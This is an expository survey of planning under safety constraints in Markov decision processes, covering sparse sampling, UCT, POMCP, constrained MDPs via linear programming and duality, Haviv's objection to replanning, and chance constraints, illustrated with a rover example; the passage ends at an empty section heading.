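# Planning under safety constraints in Markov decision processes, and solving it by Monte Carlo sampling

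## Planning by simulating possible futures

Planning under safety constraints means choosing actions over time to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. A robot may have to deliver a parcel without running down its battery, or a controller may have to keep a power grid cheap to run while preventing blackouts. Researchers usually pose such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP) with an added constraint. An MDP is a model of repeated choice under chance that came out of operations research in the 1950s. Realistic problems have too many possible situations to list, so planning programs estimate reward and risk from random samples of what might happen next, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. Most sampling planners that respect a safety limit extend earlier planners built for reward alone.

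### Markov decision processes

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state s describes everything about the present situation that matters for the future. When the planner takes action a in state s, it receives a reward R(s,a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property.

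A policy π is a rule that gives the action for each state. A randomised policy gives probabilities instead and picks the action by lot. The value of a policy from state s is the total reward it brings on average,

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward 90 steps away counts for about a hundredth of the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite: if no single reward is larger than Rmax, no value can exceed Rmax/(1−γ). Problems that end after a fixed number of steps can do without it.

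The best achievable value from each state, V∗, satisfies the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′) ].

The optimal value of a state, V∗(s), is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q∗(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, so a planner that knows Q∗ only has to pick the action with the highest value. The classical way to find V∗ is value iteration. It starts from a guess, such as zero everywhere, uses that guess to compute a new value for every state, and repeats with the new values until they converge. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy that chooses actions without randomizing, but this is no longer guaranteed once there is a limit on cost.

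As a small example, take a rover that has to reach a sampling site by one of three routes.

| Route | Expected reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Coast | 6 | 0.04 |
| Gap | 10 | 0.10 |

Failure means the rover is lost. The expected rewards already account for failed crossings. The rover's operators will accept a failure probability of at most 0.05.

As an MDP, this problem has one starting state and three actions, each of which leads to one of two end states, "arrived" or "lost". The Bellman equation at the start gives V∗ = max(4, 6, 10) = 10, so the optimal action is to take the gap. That calculation does not include the operators' limit, and taking the gap loses the rover one time in ten, twice what they allow. The usual remedy is a constrained MDP, which records harm as a cost separate from reward and caps the expected total cost.

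### Large problems and simulators

The rover's problem can be solved by hand, but larger problems are harder because a state usually combines many variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A network of 50 servers, each either up or down, has 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵. Backgammon has about 10²⁰. Value iteration visits every state on every pass, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of states. Storage also becomes a problem. With N states, a full table of transition probabilities can have on the order of N² entries for each action, and writing down a policy takes space of order N.

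*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives the planner a simulator instead of tables. This simulator, called a generative model, is a program that takes any state and action and returns the reward and a next state drawn at random with the right probabilities. The planner chooses one action for the current state instead of computing a complete policy. It takes that action, observes the next state and plans again.

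A simulator gives a planner less information than the tables, because it does not provide the probabilities. It gives more than real experience does, because the planner can return to any state and try a different action, any number of times. After a simulated rover crashes in the gap, the planner can go back and try the coast, which is impossible with a real rover. Simulators are also often easier to obtain than tables, since an engineer can write a physics simulation of a vehicle without working out the probability of each outcome. Any proof or estimate of risk made with a simulator holds for the simulated world, and applies to the real one only as far as the simulator is accurate.

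### Estimating a value by sampling

The simplest use of a simulator is to evaluate a fixed policy. Starting from state s, the planner runs the policy N times in simulation, adds up the discounted reward of each run, and takes the average:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

This is the Monte Carlo estimate. If single runs have standard deviation σ, the average has standard deviation σ/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many runs, and one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, turns this into a guarantee. When every run's total lies in a range of width b, the estimate falls within ε of the true value with probability at least 1−δ provided that

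N ≥ (b²/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

For totals between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 runs, and an error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445. The formula does not include the number of states, so a world with 10⁵⁶ states needs no more runs than a world with ten, as long as the totals have the same range.

A failure probability can also be estimated as an average, by scoring each run 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise. With 100 simulated crossings of the gap, the estimate of 0.10 has a standard deviation of 0.03, which makes it hard to compare with a limit of 0.05. For rarer failures, the same number of runs gives a larger error relative to the probability.

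Evaluating a policy is easier than finding a good one. A planner can simulate each available action, continue every run with a default policy such as random moves, and choose the action with the highest average return. But that average measures the action's value when the default policy follows it, so an action that leads to a high return only if good choices follow will get a low estimate. To estimate V∗, the planner must also choose good actions within the simulations.

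### Sparse sampling

Kearns and colleagues solved this by building a tree. The current state is the root. For each of the k actions, their algorithm calls the simulator C times and records the C next states as children of the root. It repeats the procedure from every child, and from every child of those, down to a depth H. With two actions and C = 3, the root has six children, the next level 36 nodes and the one after it 216. The algorithm gives the leaves the value zero and works back to the root, using sample averages where the Bellman equation has exact expectations:

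V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ { R(s,a) + γ (1/C) Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′) },

where the sum runs over the C sampled next states for action a, and h counts the steps still to go.

For each action, the algorithm needs only the average value of the next state, which a modest sample estimates well. This holds even though there could be millions of possible next states, and C samples may approximate their distribution very poorly. Errors further down the tree affect the estimates above them, but discounting shrinks them at each level. If sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level, and αₙ bounds the error n levels above the leaves, then αₙ₊₁ = γ(λ + αₙ). After H levels the error is at most λ/(1−γ) + γ^H·Vmax, where Vmax = Rmax/(1−γ). A small enough λ and a deep enough tree make both terms arbitrarily small.

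The resulting theorem applies to any MDP with k actions, including those with infinitely many states. The algorithm's policy has a value within ε of the optimum from every state, and choosing one action takes time of order (kC)^H. C and H depend on ε, γ and Rmax, and C also depends on k, but neither depends on the number of states.

The running time grows exponentially with the search depth. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a permitted error of 1, on a scale where values run from −10 to 10, the theorem's formulas give a depth of 79, a width C of about 5 × 10¹⁰ and a bound of roughly 10⁸⁷² steps for a single decision. To reduce the computation, Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less, which cuts the running time to about its square root. They also suggest that a planner with a rough estimate of the value function can use it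 at the leaves instead of zero.

No method removes the exponential growth altogether. In a maze of depth H where every junction offers left or right and the only reward is behind one randomly chosen final door, a planner that can only query a simulator finds the reward only by trying that door, so it needs on the order of 2^H queries. Kearns and colleagues left a gap between this lower bound, which grows polynomially in 1/ε, and their algorithm, which grows faster. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) explains that the algorithm takes about 1/ε² samples per node at each of about log(1/ε) levels, which multiply to (1/ε) raised to a power of order log(1/ε). The paper reports that no algorithm known at the time guaranteed polynomial growth in the worst case for ordinary MDPs. Its own algorithm needs only about 1/ε⁴ samples,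 but for a modified objective that adds a bonus for acting randomly.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling samples every action equally often, including those that look unpromising after a few tries. If a planner could rule out half the actions at each of D levels, the work would fall by a factor of 2^D. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a family of algorithms designed to achieve this saving by growing the tree unevenly, one simulation at a time. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the best-known of these algorithms, UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). In the common form of MCTS, each simulation has four steps.

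1. Selection. Starting at the root, the algorithm follows the tree downwards, choosing an action at each node by a rule that weighs how good the action has looked against how rarely the search has tried it.
2. Expansion. When the simulation reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds one new node for it.
3. Rollout. From the new node the simulation continues under a simple default policy, often random moves, until the process ends or later rewards no longer matter.
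4. Backpropagation. The algorithm passes the total reward back up the path. Every node on it raises its visit count by one and moves its average towards the new result.

When time runs out, the planner takes the action at the root with the highest average return, so it can stop at any moment and still have an action to take.

The selection rule comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and has to divide a budget of plays between learning which is best and playing the one that looks best. UCT treats every node of the tree as a separate bandit. In state s it picks the action with the largest value of

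Q(s,a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) ),

where Q(s,a) is the average total reward of the simulations that took action a from s, N(s,a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the number of visits to s. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. An action that the search has never tried goes first. After that, the second term shrinks as an action collects visits and creeps up while the search neglects it.

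Suppose the rover has simulated 20 crossings and uses c = 5. Three went through the gap, and one of those crashed, so the gap's average is well below its true value of 10.

| Route | Visits | Average reward | Exploration bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 4.2 | 3.87 | 8.07 |
| Coast | 12 | 6.3 | 2.50 | 8.80 |
| Gap | 3 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The coast has the best average, but UCT picks the gap because three crossings are weak evidence of the gap's value. If the new crossing earns 13, the gap's average rises by (13 − 5)/4, from 5 to 7. Without the bonus, the search might have settled on the coast after one unlucky crash.

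As simulations accumulate, the averages approach 4, 6 and 10, and the gap gets nearly all the visits. After 10,000 simulations, with the averages at their true values, the three sums balance when the safe route has had about 6 visits, the coast about 13 and the gap the rest. The search selects the gap, as the Bellman equation does, and more computation only reinforces the choice of a route that breaks the operators' limit. Concentrating visits on the gap is efficient for finding reward, but it can leave very little information about the risk of the other routes. Thirteen simulated crossings of the coast, for example, will more often than not include no crash.

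In UCT's first tests, Kocsis and Szepesvári tried it on a sailing problem, in which a boat crosses a grid of up to 40 by 40 squares under changing wind. UCT needed far fewer simulator calls than two earlier planners to reach the same accuracy. On random game trees with B moves per turn and D turns, the number of simulations it needed to find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), the same rate as alpha-beta search, the classical method for games such as chess. Kocsis and Szepesvári also stated a theorem that, for problems with a fixed horizon, the probability that UCT picks a wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations increases.

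The proof of that theorem has a gap, which *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) traces to the logarithm in the exploration bonus. The logarithm suits slot machines whose payoffs are independent and follow a fixed distribution. In a tree, an action's payoff depends on choices further down, which change as the search proceeds. The original proof needs the average payoffs to converge exponentially fast, and it justifies this with an independence condition that does not hold. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a larger bonus, proportional to N(s)^(1/4) / N(s,a)^(1/2). For an action with 100 of 10,000 visits, this is 1, compared with 0.30 under the logarithmic formula, before either is multiplied by its constant. With n simulations, the sampling error then falls in proportion to 1/√n, the usual Monte Carlo rate, but an error from inaccurate leaf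 values remains. Their theorem assumes that each action leads to one definite next state, which excludes a crossing that may end in either "arrived" or "lost". AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that combined tree search with a neural network, had already used a similar polynomial bonus instead of the logarithmic one.

Convergence in the limit also gives little indication of how long the search will take. Grill, Valko and Munos (2016), in *Blazing the trails before beating the path*, point out that UCT can do much worse than uniform sampling when a narrow good path lies inside a branch that otherwise looks bad. The search tries the branch, gets poor results and then hardly ever returns. A rare disaster inside a branch that otherwise looks good is more worrying for safety. UCT keeps returning to such a branch and will eventually sample the disaster, but whether it does so before the planner has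 to act depends on the number of simulations.

### Hidden states and POMCP

So far the planner has always known which state it is in. A real rover may not know whether the ground ahead is firm. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this: the state is hidden, and after each action the planner receives an observation o whose probability depends on the new state. The planner then has to work from its history, the sequence of its past actions and observations. What the history reveals about the present fits into a belief, a probability distribution b over the states the planner might be in. After action a and observation o, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

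b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′,a) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s).

In a variant of the rover's problem, the gap has loose ground with probability 0.2, and half of all crossings on loose ground fail, so the overall failure probability is still 0.10. The rover has a camera that reports "loose" 80% of the time when the ground is loose and 10% of the time when it is firm. If the camera reports "loose", the rover's belief that the ground is loose rises from 0.2 to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or two thirds. The probability that a crossing fails then rises to one third, and the rover should act on this updated risk.

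The exact update sums over all states, so, like value iteration, it is impractical for large problems. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) replaced both the update and the search with sampling. Its algorithm, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), stores the belief as a collection of sample states called particles. To update the belief, the algorithm draws a particle at random, runs it through the simulator with the action the planner took, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. In the rover's case, about 200 of 1,000 draws have loose ground, and about 160 of those produce the report "loose". The other 800 or so have firm ground, and about 80 of those produce the same report. Without calculating any probabilities, the algorithm therefore keeps a set of states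 in which about two thirds have loose ground, the proportion given by Bayes' theorem.

The search is UCT with histories in place of states. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from the particles, so if the planner believes the ground is loose with probability two thirds, about two thirds of the simulations take place on loose ground. The simulation then descends the tree, branching on actions and observations, and stores a copy of its current state at each node it passes. After the planner acts and receives an observation, the node matching that action and observation becomes the new root. Its particles become the new belief, and the algorithm discards the rest of the tree.

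Silver and Veness proved that the search converges to the optimal value if the belief is exact. Their proof reduces the search to UCT on an ordinary MDP and relies on the 2006 analysis, so it is also affected by the gap that Shah and colleagues found in that analysis. In practice, the belief is not exact. Particles can die out over a long run, so Silver and Veness added new ones by slightly altering those that remained. An unlikely state may also have no particle. With 1,000 particles, this happens more than a third of the time for a dangerous state of probability 0.001, and the search then plans as if the danger did not exist.

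The experiments included *rocksample*, a benchmark in which a Mars rover has to find out which rocks on a grid are valuable, sample those and leave. With 12,544 states and one second per move, POMCP scored 20.7, against about 21.4 for the best planners that use full probability tables. With more than seven million states, too many for those planners, it scored 15.3, twice the 7.6 achieved by simulation without a tree. The tree gave only a small benefit in a game of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states, because the actions differed little in value and the results of single runs varied widely.

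The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player senses only what is nearby. Without any knowledge of the game, POMCP averaged 260 points and plain rollouts averaged 130. A food pellet earns 10 points, eating a ghost earns 25, each step loses 1 and dying loses 100. Dying therefore cancels out the points from ten pellets, and the search trades the two off like any other rewards. A player that dies more often can still score higher if it eats enough, and POMCP has no setting that lets the user limit the death rate to, say, below 5%.

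## Limits on expected cost, 1960s to 1999

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the limit that POMCP lacks. Each action has a cost C(s,a) as well as a reward R(s,a), so a policy π has two expected totals,

V_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ]  and  V_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ,aₜ) ],

where t counts steps from zero and the first state comes from a known distribution β. The problem is to

maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ d,

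where d is the cost limit. With K kinds of cost there are K such inequalities. A policy that satisfies them all is feasible. The candidates include policies that remember the whole history and policies that draw lots.

For the rover, the cost is 1 if it is lost and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of a route is then the probability of losing the rover, and the limit d = 0.05 allows at most a 5% chance of that. Discounting would distort this measure on a longer mission. With γ = 0.95, a loss after 20 steps would count as only 0.36 of a loss. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives cost its own discount factor, which can be 1 when the number of steps is fixed.

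The starting distribution matters more in a constrained MDP than in an ordinary one, where a single policy can be optimal from every state. Csaba Szepesvári, one of the two inventors of UCT, gives a two-state example in the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), in which only the first step counts. A process that starts on the left can stay there, for no reward and no cost, or cross to the right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A process that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The expected cost must not exceed zero. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best policy crosses with probability 2/3. If it starts there with probability 0.8, the best policy crosses with probability 1/4, because the process starts on the right less often and so there is less negative cost to offset the crossings.

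### Visit frequencies and the linear program

Operations researchers approached this problem through linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. According to *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012), d'Epenoux wrote the discounted MDP as a linear program in 1960, and De Ghellinck and Manne did the same for long-run average reward that year. Linear programming was one of several methods for ordinary MDPs, but it had the advantage that a limit on cost only adds one more inequality. Derman and Klein pointed out in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (1965) that it could therefore handle large numbers of side constraints that would be difficult for dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. Derman's 1970 textbook included a chapter on such constrained problems. As late as 1983,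 in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, Kallenberg knew of no other technique for solving them.

The variables of the program are discounted visit frequencies,

x(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The variable x(s,a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Every visit earns the same reward R(s,a), so the total reward is the sum of R(s,a)x(s,a) over all states and actions. The total cost is the same sum with C in place of R. Both are linear in x.

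Not every set of numbers can be the visit frequencies of a policy. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere, so for each state s′

Σₐ x(s′,a) = β(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

The left side counts visits to s′. On the right are the processes that start in s′ and those that arrive from other states or from s′ itself, multiplied by γ because they arrive one step later. The full linear program is

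maximise Σ R(s,a) x(s,a)
subject to the flow equation for every state,
Σ C(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d, and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The solution gives the policy directly. In each state, the planner takes each action in proportion to its frequency:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′).

If x is 3 for turning left and 1 for turning right, the policy turns left with probability 3/4. In states that are never visited, the policy can choose any action.

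This policy has the frequencies x. Once π is fixed, the only unknowns in the flow equations are the total visits to each state. When γ is less than 1, the equations have exactly one solution, so the totals must be those in x. The same argument shows that memory is unnecessary, because the visit frequencies of a policy that uses its whole history also satisfy the flow equations, and the formula for π turns them into a memoryless policy with the same expected reward and cost.

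Without discounting, a fixed rule for each state may not be enough. Kallenberg gives an example with three states and a long-run average criterion. State 2 earns 1 per step, and the process never leaves it. The process can stay in state 3 or move from there to state 2, and it must leave state 1 for state 2 or state 3. It starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/16, 3/16 and 9/16, and its expected long-run share of time in state 2 must not exceed one half. The optimal policy always moves from state 1 to state 2. On the first step only, it also moves from state 3 to state 2 with probability 1/9, which brings the share to exactly one half. Repeating this randomisation at every step would eventually move the process out of state 3 and break the limit. The best fixed rule achieves a share of only 7/16. For undiscounted total cost over an infinite horizon, Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013),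 in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, showed that a memoryless randomised policy is optimal under some technical conditions, provided the linear program has an optimal solution.

### The rover's best plan

The rover makes a single decision, so the three variables are simply the probabilities of taking each route:

maximise 4x_safe + 6x_coast + 10x_gap
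subject to x_safe + x_coast + x_gap = 1,
0.04x_coast + 0.10x_gap ≤ 0.05, and all x ≥ 0.

| Plan | Expected reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Coast | 6 | 0.04 |
| Coast 5/6, gap 1/6 | 6.67 | 0.05 |
| Safe 1/2, gap 1/2 | 7 | 0.05 |
| Gap | 10 | 0.10 |

The optimal plan is to toss a fair coin between the safe route and the gap, which earns a reward of 7 at a risk of exactly 0.05. The best single route within the limit is the coast, which earns 6. The optimal plan never uses the coast, because taking the safe route 60% of the time and the gap 40% has the same risk as the coast, 0.04, and earns 6.4.

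Randomising helps here because no single route uses up the whole allowance. In a larger problem with N states and K cost limits, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. A linear program that has an optimal solution always has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints, not counting the requirements that variables be at least zero. Here there are N + K constraints. Each visited state needs at least one nonzero variable, for the action taken there, which leaves at most K for additional actions. (States that are never visited drop out of the count, along with their flow equations.) With one cost limit, the policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

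Ross proved this bound for long-run average reward and cost in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989), assuming that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Feinberg and Shwartz proved the corresponding result for discounted problems, including some with infinitely many states, in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996).

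A policy that randomises in only one state may still make many random choices, one on each visit to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz also constructed optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the number of random choices over a whole run. With a single constraint and long-run averages, Ross found that a round-robin policy, which rotates between actions without randomising, is also optimal. A rover that made the crossing every day could alternate between the safe route and the gap, but one that crosses only once has to choose at random or take the safe route.

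Szepesvári points out that randomising can be hard to defend. If a self-driving car chooses between manoeuvres at random, its engineers can make the choice reproducible by storing the random seed, but they still have to explain to anyone injured why the car took the riskier option. The rover's plan raises the same difficulty, because it meets the operators' limit only on average, and half of the rovers that follow it face a risk of 0.10.

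### The multiplier and the dual problem

Another way to handle the limit is to charge for cost. Let λ ≥ 0 be a price per unit of cost, called a multiplier, and define

g(λ) = maxπ [ V_R(π) − λV_C(π) ] + λd.

For a fixed λ, the maximum is the optimal value of an ordinary MDP with reward R − λC, which value iteration can find. A feasible policy has V_C(π) ≤ d, so subtracting λ(V_C(π) − d) from its reward cannot lower the total. Hence

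V_R(π) ≤ V_R(π) − λ(V_C(π) − d) ≤ g(λ).

For every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on the expected reward of any feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. The duality gap is the difference between the minimum bound and the best expected reward among feasible policies.

The dual also follows from the linear program, by attaching a multiplier v(s) to each flow equation and λ to the cost inequality:

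minimise Σ β(s)v(s) + λd
subject to v(s) ≥ R(s,a) − λC(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) for all s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

These inequalities replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with one inequality for each action, so for a given λ, the smallest v that satisfies them is the optimal value function for the reward R − λC. A finite linear program with an optimal solution has the same optimal value as its dual, so the duality gap is zero for any discounted CMDP with finitely many states and actions, as long as a feasible policy exists and randomised policies are allowed.

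*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) extended this to countably many states under suitable conditions. Earlier methods for approximating such problems by finite ones had mostly assumed a Slater condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit, and Altman removed that assumption. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out the theory, from visit frequencies to the linear program and its dual.

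The function g has a simple shape. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Each of them contributes a straight line in λ, V_R(π) + λ(d − V_C(π)), and g(λ) is the height of the highest line. The maximum of finitely many lines is convex and piecewise linear, with a corner wherever the best policy changes. The rover has three lines:

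| Price λ | Safe: 4 + 0.05λ | Coast: 6 + 0.01λ | Gap: 10 − 0.05λ | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 60 | 7 | 6.6 | 7 | 7 |
| 90 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The lowest bound is 7, at λ = 60. This equals the reward of the coin toss, so the duality gap is zero. If the operators do not randomise, the best feasible reward falls to 6 while the bound stays at 7, so the gap is 1.

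The optimal multiplier is the extra reward per unit of extra cost allowed when the limit is loosened slightly. Raising the rover's limit from 0.05 to 0.06 lets it take the gap 60% of the time, which increases its expected reward from 7 to 7.6. The multiplier is therefore 0.6 / 0.01 = 60.

The slope of g is d − V_C(π), where π is the best policy at the current λ. If that policy breaks the limit, the slope is negative and λ should rise. If it stays below the limit, λ should fall. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, used this slope to search for λ with a standard root-finding method. The search typically took 10 to 30 rounds. Each round solved a complete unconstrained problem, which in their Mars simulations had four million states at each time step. When solving even one such problem completely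 is infeasible, a planner can adjust λ from simulations, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) do in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*.

Even with the correct multiplier λ, an ordinary MDP solver can return the wrong policy. At λ = 60, the two routes tie, since the safe route has a value of 4 and the gap has a value of 10 − 6 = 4. The solver may therefore choose the gap every time, at twice the permitted risk. The even split comes from also requiring the expected cost to equal the limit. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only the even mix is safe if the opponent adapts.

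Another weakness of using λ is that no value of it makes the coast the best choice, because the coast beats the safe route only when λ is below 50 and beats the gap only when λ is above about 67. Yet the coast is the best plan for operators who refuse to choose a route at random. A fixed penalty for losing the rover has the same weakness.

### Computing randomised and deterministic policies

If policies can be randomised, a CMDP is not much harder to solve than an ordinary MDP. The linear program has one variable for each state and action, one constraint for each state and one for each cost limit, and it can be solved in time polynomial in its size. That size is still a problem for large models. The network of 50 servers from the previous section would need about 10¹⁵ variables for each action.

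Deterministic policies are harder to optimise. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding the best one is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which none is known.

Szepesvári gives a short version of the proof, which starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Given a map of N towns joined by one-way roads, the question is whether a round trip can visit every town exactly once. To turn this into a CMDP, make each town a state and each road an action, and pay a reward of 1 for every departure from the home town. A deterministic policy that returns home every m steps earns

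1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

An upper and a lower bound can together force this total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). Only a round trip of N steps gives this value, and a deterministic policy cannot visit a town twice on one trip, so a feasible policy exists exactly when the map has a Hamiltonian cycle. With four towns and γ = 1/2, the required total is 16/15. A loop of three towns gives 8/7, which is too high, and a route that never returns gives 1, which is too low. A randomised policy could mix these two routes and reach 16/15 without making the full tour, so this proof does not carry over to randomised policies.

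The linear program also requires reward and cost to have the same discount factor. Feinberg showed that with several discount factors, even finding the best memoryless policy with a fixed rule for each state is NP-hard.

### Haviv's objection

A planner that uses a simulator usually replans after every step. This is harmless in an ordinary MDP, because a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal from every state it can reach (Bellman's principle). Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that this principle can fail when there is a limit on expected cost.

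Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give the numbers of Haviv's example. The process may spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in bad states. From the start, it goes with probability one half to a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the planner makes the only choice. Action a leads to $10 per step and few visits to bad states. Action b leads to $20 per step, with 10% of the time in bad states.

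A plan made at the start cannot include b, because the average would be 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, so the optimal plan is to take a. Once the process has reached y, however, b earns twice as much as a, and its 10% is within the limit. A planner that solved the problem again at y with the original limit would therefore switch to b, and over many runs it would average 15%.

Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. The region the process might have entered instead accounts for 0.5 × 20% = 10% of the overall 12.5%. This leaves 2.5% for the half of runs that reach y, so the limit there is 2.5%/0.5 = 5%, which rules out b. Kurečka and colleagues make the same point about a 50/50 gamble with a cost of C if lost, which adds C/2 to the policy's expected cost even when the gamble is won.

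Bellman's principle can be restored by making the remaining budget b part of the state. For a discounted problem, the new equation is

V(s,b) = max { R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′,b(s′)) },

where the planner chooses both an action a and a budget b(s′) for each possible next state, subject to

C(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s′) ≤ b.

Budgets that no policy can meet have value −∞. To allow randomised policies, the planner can also choose at random among several such choices, as long as their average cost stays within b. In the rover's coin toss, the safe route gets a budget of 0 and the gap a budget of 0.10, which average 0.05. To an observer who applied the original limit at the edge of the gap, the rover would appear to break it. The budget is continuous, so adding it to the state makes the problem larger, and tree-search planners need a rule for updating it after each step.

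The remaining budget can also become far too generous. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, sensible behaviour leaves the person broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, always being broke after a win would raise the average only to 20.8%, so the optimal plan is to squander the winnings. A safety limit on expected cost permits similar recklessness in rare situations.

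Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, a limit that must hold on every run with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan had already studied such limits in *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991). A sample-path constraint stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, and a policy that satisfies it at the start also satisfies it from every later state. But no policy can satisfy it in Haviv's example, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad states whatever the planner does. It is also of little use for a single irreversible failure, such as losing the rover on the crossing, because a limit on every run would forbid every route except the safe one.

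Chong and colleagues propose applying the limit only to what the planner's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would apply to time in bad states after actions a and b, and would ignore the region that the planner cannot avoid. Action b is then optimal both from the start and from y. However, the overall average rises to 15%, so this solution suits operators who want to judge each decision by its consequences, but not those who need the original 12.5% limit to hold for the whole mission.

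Unlike the cost limit, the multiplier that weights cost against reward can stay the same throughout the process. Chong and colleagues proved that when a policy and a multiplier satisfy their optimality conditions at the start, the Bellman equation for the reward minus the multiplier times the cost holds, with the same multiplier, at every state the policy can reach. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision process* (Misra and colleagues, 2023) builds on the problem with this combined reward for tasks in which a controller must reach a target and avoid an unsafe region. It treats the problem as a zero-sum game and solves it with a form of value iteration. Haviv's difficulty is a natural concern for such tasks because it arises when a process can end up in separate regions with no way back, and here one region is the target and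 another is failure.

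## Limits on the probability of failure, 1977 to 2016

Shortly before each of NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers reached the Martian atmosphere, ground operators had to decide whether to correct its course. They compared the probability of a safe landing with a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. According to Ono and colleagues, this is how most space missions express their safety requirements, as an explicit limit on the probability of failure. Planners call such a limit a chance constraint. If F is the set of failure states, it reads

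P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) ≤ d.

A limit on expected cost mixes how often harm occurs with how bad it is. An expected repair bill of $5,000 can mean damage of $100,000 in one run out of 20, or of $5 million in one run out of 1,000. Such a limit also requires a figure for the damage. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode, where the planner's reward is the plant's yield. They consider it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the same number when lives are at stake. A chance constraint only requires the operators to state how often failure may happen. However, it treats all failures alike, so a tank one centimetre above its maximum level counts as much as a flood. Planners later adopted limits on the average of the worst outcomes, which take severity into account.

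### From reservoirs to Markov decision processes

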